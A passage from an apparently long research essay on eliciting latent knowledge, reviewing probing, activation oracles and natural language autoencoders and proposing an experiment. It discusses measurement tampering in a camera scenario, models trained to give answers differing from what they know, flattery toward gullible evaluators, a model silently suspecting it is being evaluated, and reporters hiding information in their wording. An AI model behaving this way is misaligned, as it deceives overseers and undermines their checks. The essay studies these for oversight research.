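and a language model can supply the probability. Earlier studies had found that better language models predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters.

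Oh and Schuler used two collections of reading times. In one, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace. In the other, a device tracked the eyes of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already accounted for factors such as word length. In every model family and both collections, the smallest model's surprisal improved the prediction most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and collection.

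The larger models made most of their errors on nouns and adjectives, especially names, where they predicted faster reading times than people actually had. Suppose a reader gives the next name in an article a probability of 1 in 64, which is 6 bits of surprisal. A large model trained on thousands of similar articles containing the name might give it 1 in 4, or 2 bits. The model would then predict that the reader hardly slows down.

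The match between language models and human readers also seems to peak. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied both the size of models and the amount of text they learned from. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and less well with further training.

I doubt this tells us much about concepts. The large model in the example can predict who is likely to appear in the article better than the reader can, but its concept of a person could be exactly the same. Reading times show that a model's expectations have diverged from ours, as they must in any system that predicts better than we do.

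### Brains and similarity judgements

Comparisons with human brains mostly suggest the opposite. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people who were reading, listening or watching. Most fit a linear map that predicts brain activity from a model's activations on the same material, and score the map by how well its predictions correlate with the real scans.

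Several of the studies found that larger models do better. In Antonello and colleagues' study, the score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. The review concludes that models and brains are probably converging on the same picture of the world, as Huh and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest.

However, a larger model also gives the linear map more numbers to work with. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by comparing each trained model with an untrained copy of the same size and design. The benefit of size then shrank or reversed. In another, Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions. Further training made its predictions of text more accurate but didn't bring it closer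 to the brain. The review counts the evidence as favourable overall, but the two studies that try to separate likeness to the brain from model size and quantity of data suggest a plateau at best.

A more direct way to compare concepts is the odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects (*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, 2025). To get a model's choice, researchers find the two objects with the most similar embeddings and take the third as the odd one out.

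*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from the 70-billion-parameter text model LLaMA 3 to predict the human choices. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and disagreement between people limits accuracy to about 68%. The model stayed below that limit.

How researchers question a model can matter more than which concepts it has. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) mapped the similarities between things in three ways, using feature lists, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. It then measured how much of the variation in each human map a language model's maps could explain.

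| Model's map comes from | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings of pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The paper takes this as a sign that the model had no stable set of concepts. But a model that could list features in a way so similar to people's must have held most of the relevant structure, and may have just been bad at giving numerical ratings. The language models were also from 2023 and much weaker than today's.

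None of this evidence can show what happens beyond human ability. The odd-one-out task defines people's choices as the right answers, so no model can do better than people at it. The task can show only whether a model that is better than people at other things still sorts objects as they do.

### Human concepts in the training data

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and the words in it already divide the world in human ways. If the model sorts animals and tools as people do, it may have learned this from us rather than from the world. Image classifiers have a similar problem, because people took the photographs and chose the categories.

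This confound makes models look more like people, so it can't easily explain why vision models diverge from people or why language models' predictions diverge from readers' expectations. It does weaken the evidence that language models resemble people, including their fit to brain activity.

Someone who wants a translator that is easy to build may not care why a model's concepts resemble human ones. If developers keep training predictors on human text, the predictors will keep picking up human concepts. But the resemblance should be weakest where people have written least, and nobody has written about the transistor quirk that corrupts the SmartVault's camera.

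Testing whether models can learn human concepts from the world itself requires models that learned without human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Models trained only on simulated planets also learn without human examples.

### What AlphaZero learned without us

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside the network. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers wrote rules by hand for scoring features such as king safety.

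For each concept, they trained linear probes on about 100,000 positions from human games, with a separate probe for each layer at many stages of the network's training. The probes could barely read most concepts until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they could recover many of them well, usually from the first half of the network. Probes on the bare board or on an untrained network generally did badly. This check matters because Sutter and colleagues showed that a powerful enough map can find almost anything in a random network.

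The team also used the number of pieces on each side to try to reproduce AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. The weights that worked best settled close to the values that chess teachers give to beginners, such as how many pawns a rook is worth, so AlphaZero had learned roughly those values on its own.

This is good evidence that some human concepts come from the problem and not from copying people. But chess is a favourable case, because the network receives the board as separate pieces on separate squares and so doesn't have to discover the concept of a piece.

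A few concepts also followed something like Olah's curve. As AlphaZero got stronger during training, the network's match with Stockfish's score for threats rose and then fell. After about 100,000 steps, the score for material (the total value of the pieces) became harder to read from the later layers. These could be early signs of other concepts replacing human ones.

Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. Stockfish plays out a series of captures before it scores a position, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to look ahead. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score erred most in White's favour. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently taken account of the capture, which Stockfish leaves to its search. A translator would have to undo this difference, but it isn't very alien.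 More worryingly, most of the patterns that an automatic method found in the later layers remain unexplained.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lacked. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another because the better line contains more of some concept, or less. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activation after $t$ moves of the line it chose, and $z_t^-$ is the activation after $t$ moves of a worse line, they look for a vector $v$ with

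$$v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every }t,$$

or the reverse for something that AlphaZero avoids. Among the vectors that fit, they favour those with few non-zero entries. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something difficult.

They then applied two filters, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games than from its activity on positions from human games. This removed 27.1%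 of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing its moves and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

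In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, where it provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moves it to the central square. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king slightly exposed, which makes it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. The grandmaster had missed the idea but called it "clever". Every part of the plan is familiar to a strong player. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it thinks a concept applies, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early.

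The lessons didn't always work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the paper, describes a concept that involves playing for space rather than winning back a lost pawn. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a later puzzle on the same theme. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

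The study had no comparison group that saw solutions to unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The authors acknowledge this, and call the result a proof of concept. A bigger limitation for our purposes is the first filter. The experiment shows that the best players in the world can learn some of the concepts that a weaker network can learn. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's useful concepts are beyond people, because the researchers had already thrown out whatever the weaker network couldn't pick up. (Many of those vectors were probably useless rather than profound, since a vector can fit a single position and mean nothing elsewhere.)

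Still, a few worked examples apparently conveyed part of an idea that nobody had put into words. Like the neologisms, this method adds to the human vocabulary instead of translating into it. It also took world champions to learn the idea this way, and a vault owner may have no equivalent expertise.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

AlphaZero arrived at many human concepts while learning to win at chess. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe a model that became very good at prediction, apparently without arriving at the human concepts for what it predicted. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

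In Newton's theory, how bodies move next depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state. To test whether the transformer relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues briefly trained it further on 100 small artificial tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. A model that relied on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for nearly identical states, and similar answers for very different ones.

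They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, all of them nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true state led the same program to Newton's law.

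This test may have been partly unfair. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a star, so an orbit contains very little information about the planet's own mass. A model that only has to predict positions hardly needs that mass, but the force depends on it, and the comparison model received it directly. This doesn't fully explain the result, since three of the five formulas also left out distance.

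In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. They took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to report the position on the board. The boards the models reported were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves. The models seem to have kept only as much of the board as they needed for their predictions. A model that predicts camera footage could lose track of the diamond in the same way.

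Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the orbit model failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the transformer learn a separate embedding for each bin, starting from random numbers, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins were unrelated at first. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which bins were next to each other. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model with such a poor map of space can't work out distances reliably, let alone forces.

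They trained new models on simpler data, with coordinates as ordinary numbers and some noise added so that the models learned to recover from small errors. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When a model was given the last 100 positions, linear probes could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The model with the longer history had apparently taken Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it, and the model with the shorter history had taken Newton's approach of working out the next position from the force.

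This convincingly explains why the original model had no clear notion of force, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They tested whether the model relies on a quantity when it learns something new, while a probe shows only that the quantity is available in the network. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

Both of the new models in the reply used concepts that people already have, which is encouraging. It is less encouraging that the ellipse model predicted better over long stretches, because training for accuracy alone would have favoured it. Researchers who wanted a model that used forces had to restrict its input. Two models can therefore be excellent at the same task and use human concepts, but still differ in which human questions they can easily be used to answer.

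The missing concept is easy to supply in this case. Every planet in Liu and colleagues' data orbits the same sun, so the force per unit of mass is one over the square of the distance, and a reporter can calculate it from the planet's position in one short line. But the reporter, not the model, would be applying Newton's law, and it could do so only because people already know that law. For a mechanism that no person has understood, there would be no known law to apply.

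## What translation costs when it is measured

Researchers judged the probes in the chess and orbit studies by how accurately they recovered a quantity. Accuracy is a poor measure of how difficult the translation is, because a large probe can do much of the computation itself.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned anything about random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Yet in the lowest layer, the probe was 96.3% accurate on random tags and only 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech.

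### Counting the bits in a readout

Their alternative is to measure how well the activations help to compress the labels. Suppose Alice has a list of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. If there are $n$ labels with $K$ possible values, sending them directly takes $n\log_2 K$ bits. If they share a probe that gives the correct label $y_i$ a probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ when it sees activation $x_i$, she needs only about

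$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. But Bob doesn't start out with the probe, so the total has to include the cost of getting it to him.

With a "variational code", Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, which takes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that the two agreed on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution that training arrives at. The first term, the divergence between them, is the price of the probe. A weight that can be quite wrong without spoiling the predictions is cheap, because Alice can send it imprecisely.

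With an "online code", Alice sends no weights. She sends the first $t_1$ labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on those labels in exactly the same way. She uses that probe to compress the next block of labels, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If $\theta_j$ is the probe trained on the first $j$ blocks, the total is

$$t_1\log_2 K-\sum_j\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(\text{block } j+1).$$

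In an invented example, trainers have 1,600 scenes, half of them with a diamond, and two predictors, A and B. A probe on either predictor eventually reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 100 labels on A and 800 on B. If the probe's confidence matches its accuracy, encoding a label takes an average of 0.08 bits at 99% accuracy, 0.47 at 90%, 0.81 at 75% and 0.97 at 60%.

| Labels | Accuracy on A | Bits for A | Accuracy on B | Bits for B |
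|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 99% | 8 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 99% | 16 | 75% | 162 |
| 401–800 | 99% | 32 | 90% | 188 |
| 801–1,600 | 99% | 65 | 99% | 65 |
| Total | | 221 | | 612 |

The final probes are equally accurate, but B's labels take almost three times as many bits as A's. If Bob had started with the finished probe, the labels would have taken 129 bits in either case. The remaining 92 bits for A and 482 for B come from learning the probe.

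For ELMo, code length distinguished parts of speech from random tags much better than accuracy did. In the lowest layer, the variational code took 163,000 bits for parts of speech and 267,000 for random tags, and the online code gave similar figures. One layer up, the variational lengths were 85,000 and 470,000 bits. Voita and Titov's training method also pruned unneeded units from the probe, keeping 82 of 2,000 hidden units for parts of speech and 351 for random tags in the lowest layer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while ranking them by code length gave the wrong order for none.

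The variational code mostly measures description length, while the online code measures how many labels it takes to find the probe. The two agreed in these experiments but could differ, because a short probe can still take many labels to find. Neither code counts running time, and both give only upper limits, since a better probe or training method might lower them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as the two standard ways to compute code lengths for deep networks.

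### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take a different approach, which is to fix the reader's abilities in advance. One chooses a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed readers, such as all linear probes, or all programs that finish within a second. The uncertainty about a fact $Y$ that remains after the best allowed reader has seen the activation $X$ is

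$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ gives to the right answer. The usable information is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information, which ignores how much computation the reader needs. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The theorem on natural latents also ignores how much computation is needed.

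In the earlier example, the diamond is in the room exactly when the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. Suppose each node is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. A linear probe on the two nodes can do no better than a coin toss, so it can use 0 bits. A probe that can compare the nodes gets the full bit. If the predictor compares them in a later layer, a linear probe can read the full bit there. A translator can therefore benefit from computation the predictor has already done, because computation can increase usable information even though it can never increase mutual information.

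The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$, which helps here because researchers could raise the time limit step by step and plot how much information a reader can use at each limit. This would measure the running time that code lengths leave out. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples if $\mathcal V$ isn't too rich. For typical families of readers, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many labelled scenes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the idea to compare models, and notes that a model can hold a lot of information about something in a form that lets a given reader extract very little of it.

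On scenes that people understand, the true answers and the human answers have the same code length, so neither measure separates translation from imitation. Separating them requires labels that include scenes that fool people.

### Readout in larger models

Studies of how readout changes with model size mostly report accuracy. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, and concluded that language models represent this distinction linearly once they are large enough. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues found that some models have no consistent "truth direction", and that more capable models have stronger ones, particularly when statements contain negations. Both results suggest that readout gets easier as models improve, at least for facts that people can check. However, Usama and Chang found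 that their probe for correct answers was almost useless when applied to a second model.

Even a linear probe gets somewhat longer in a larger model, because it has one weight for each number in an activation. A probe has 4,096 weights for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version, so it only doubles in size while the model grows almost ninefold. If that pattern held for a translator, its size would keep growing but shrink relative to the predictor's, as Christiano suspected of its running time. But this counts raw weights, and the code length could grow faster or slower.

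### Models that know more than they say

To find out whether a trained reporter translates or imitates, researchers need a model whose knowledge differs from its answers. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on prompts without "Bob", where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tested them on prompts with "Bob", where the two differ. Across 12 datasets, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

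This is good news for translation, because nothing in the training labels favored the truth over the model's answer. However, a short period of fine-tuning probably leaves the model's earlier knowledge in place. People can also answer the questions used, so there was little mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, uses a setup closer to the SmartVault. Each of its four text datasets has several measurements that are supposed to show whether something happened, and tampering can make all of them falsely positive. A detector is given a model that predicts the measurements well and has to pick out the false positives. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

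In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for fallible human supervisors and trained stronger models on their labels, mistakes included. GPT-4, trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model with an extra reward for confidence, performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Larger student models repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

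That last result seems to contradict Yudkowsky's expectation that a more capable model will learn to predict the person at the button. One explanation is that a weak model's mistakes are effectively noise to the student, while human mistakes may be easier to predict because people have written a great deal that reveals them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points to another of Burns and colleagues' results, that students recovered the truth better after unsupervised training on material related to the task. This suggests that a concept is easier to elicit once it is prominent in the model. But students still copied some of the weak model's errors, and flattery is a simple habit that can earn a lot of reward.

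In the same paper, Harris, Corra and colleagues tried to train this habit out by telling the model how gullible its evaluator was. They gave a language model one-digit additions, each with a user's answer, and trained it to judge whether the answer was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ points for accepting one, where $s$ was between 0.5 and 1.5 and was described in the prompt. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who tolerates no mistakes.

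Models trained with accurate labels accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs hardly improved. The test also requires less extrapolation than it seems to, because training already rewarded the model more for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it whenever $s$ was below 1. A model that gives the answers a strict evaluator would reward is still simulating an evaluator, though a better one.

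### Translators that answer in ordinary language

A probe answers only one question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained something much closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The question might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark before the sentence is a slot for one activation. At each slot, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

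$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The oracle's training set had about a million examples. Most asked for the words just before or after the activations, some asked about hidden instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. Training the oracle as a translator took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on the similar H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training time therefore grew roughly in proportion to model size. The oracle trained on 65 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train language models of this kind.

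The oracle's description length is also modest, because the oracle starts as a copy of the model and one only has to specify the adapter, a set of small changes to its weights. But the copy also contains everything the model has learned about people and the world, so an imitator that started from it could have an equally short description.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on knowledge that never appears in the text. In one test, they used models fine-tuned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another, they fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time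 for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of an open model was right about 5% of the time.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what information the fine-tuned models contained. The models answered over 80% of open questions about the biographies correctly, but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. A low score may therefore mean that the model's knowledge of the fact is fragile, rather than that the oracle can't translate it. The oracle also isn't trained to express uncertainty and often guesses.

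In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the training questions with ones about what a model would reason next, and supplied activations from five layers instead of one. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Oracles still made things up frequently. On a Taboo test, one was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers that at least eight of ten repeated samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but about four-fifths of the questions went unanswered. A vault owner might accept that if the unanswered questions weren't the ones about break-ins.

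### Rewarding a description for what it preserves

Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the activation is $h$, the description is $z$ and the rebuilt activation is $R(z)$, training minimises the average of

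$$\|h-R(z)\|^2.$$

Some winners of the ELK prize had proposed much the same thing, and ARC objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they skipped an initial stage of training on ordinary summaries. Some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. With that stage and a penalty for drifting from it, the descriptions stayed readable and preserved 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

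The descriptions often contain false details, such as a book title that isn't in the text. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

The method is still useful. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being evaluated in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

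A translator takes much more computation than an oracle. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The translator then writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore takes five million tokens, which is about the limit of what the researchers consider practical. So a translator can be practical to train but still too slow to use on everything.

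Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate reading from answering. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation, and another, which never sees the activation, answers questions from the reconstruction. They used readers of several sizes on two target models, which gives a rough idea of how large a reader has to be. These are the shares of the available marks after one round of their main training method:

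| Reader | Reading Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Reading Mistral Small (24 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 47% | 50% |
| A copy of the target model | 51% | 52% |

A reader of a given size did no worse on the model that was three times as large. With further rounds, the 4-billion-parameter reader reached 64% on Mistral, better than Mistral's own copy at 59%. This mildly supports the view that translators needn't grow with the predictor, but two models from different companies can't establish a trend. The task is also the wrong one for the SmartVault, because the reader succeeds if it recovers the text that the model saw, which is equivalent to recovering the camera footage.

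### Reading the state or guessing from the text

Most tests of these translators have the same weakness. An oracle can reconstruct roughly what the text said from the activations, then answer as any reader would. This is close to what the human simulator does.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving a language model only the original text and the question. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier work, such as a country's currency, Llama 3 averaged 64% accuracy from the text alone. A translator trained to read Llama's activations also scored 64%. With a second model, Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% with the translator. When the researchers gave the translator knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to answer from its own knowledge and present that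 as the target's.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) kept the text the same and changed the model's situation. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and collected 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either case. The oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete problems on 53 of the 54 fragments, and never identified what was missing. They also edited the model's earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before the part it had read.

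The result with the fragments is less conclusive than it looks, because the activations at those words may not have contained the difference. A probe trained to separate the two cases would settle that. There was also some evidence that the oracle was really reading the activations. When the researchers shifted a model's activations slightly towards "pirate", the oracle detected the shift before the text visibly changed. Bauer and colleagues think part of the poor performance came from a habit of answering "no". On one test for flattery, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But it gave "yes" a higher probability for a flattering case than for an honest one 83% of the time, so it had picked up information that its yes-or-no answers didn't convey.

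Training an oracle further on the model it has to read can make it worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from the Taboo models. When reading models that were trained only on the game and gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. These models are easier to read than Karvonen and colleagues' versions, which were also trained on ordinary conversation. Probes could still find the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it.

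A plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret, which was present in every training example and was never the right answer. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe* reports a related failure, in which oracles built from a model that already had a quirk rarely identified it. This is a serious problem for a reporter trained alongside its predictor, because developers may not have an earlier version without the unwanted behaviour, and some behaviours emerge during the main stage of training.

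It also means that a failed translation doesn't show that translation is costly. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, a simple probe could extract the information, but training had produced a reporter that didn't pass it on.

### An experiment that would compare the two costs

None of these studies measures the best translator and the best imitator on the same predictors as the predictors improve. A simulated world would make this possible, because the simulator records what really happens. Researchers could train a series of predictors on footage of simulated rooms in which objects move and someone occasionally tampers with a camera. Each predictor would have more parameters and training than the last, and the best should forecast the footage better than any person can. A second series, also trained on human descriptions of the scenes, would show how much easier translation becomes when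 a predictor has learned from people.

The questions would be the same for every scene: whether the diamond is in the room, who moved it, and whether anyone altered the camera. Each scene needs two sets of answers, the true ones from the simulator and those of people who watched the footage. The scenes should include cases where people have the data but can't interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its owner video and laser measurements. The owner can't make sense of the measurements, but the AI can use them to judge distances.

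Researchers would then fit one reporter, the translator, to the true answers and another, the imitator, to the human answers. Both would get equal effort and equal access to the predictor's state, so the imitator could use any model of people that the state contains. For each reporter, researchers would record its code length, its running time per question, and the labels and computation needed to find it. People disagree with one another, so no imitator can match every human answer. To compare the reporters fairly, researchers would therefore set both the same target, such as 95% of the information that the best available reader can extract about the answers each was fitted to. Plotting each measurement separately against the predictor's forecasting ability would show whether the translator's curve rises and where, if anywhere, it crosses the imitator's.

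Several checks are necessary. Fitting reporters to untrained predictors and to random answers would show how much the reporter computes itself. Comparing the reporter with a reader that sees only the footage would show what the predictor's state adds. Some kinds of tampering should appear only in the final test, in case the reporter has only learned to recognise the kinds it saw in training.

Fitting a translator to the truth in tampered scenes uses labels that real trainers wouldn't have. The experiment therefore needs another reporter, trained only on scenes that people understand and tested on scenes that fool them. If this reporter gives the true answers wherever translation has the lower cost and the human answers wherever imitation does, then cost determines which reporter training produces. If it imitates people even where translation has a much lower cost, something else determines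 the result, and penalizing cost won't be enough.

If the best translator that researchers find is large, a smaller one may still exist. The forecast is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose that the imitator takes 20,000 bits at every predictor size, and that the translator grows from 2,000 bits to 3,000 when the predictor's training computation rises tenfold. If the translator keeps growing by the same factor, it becomes larger than the imitator after about five more tenfold increases. If the second measurement should have been 2,400 bits, this takes about twelve. Researchers would need to measure many sizes, with several training runs at each, to tell these cases apart.
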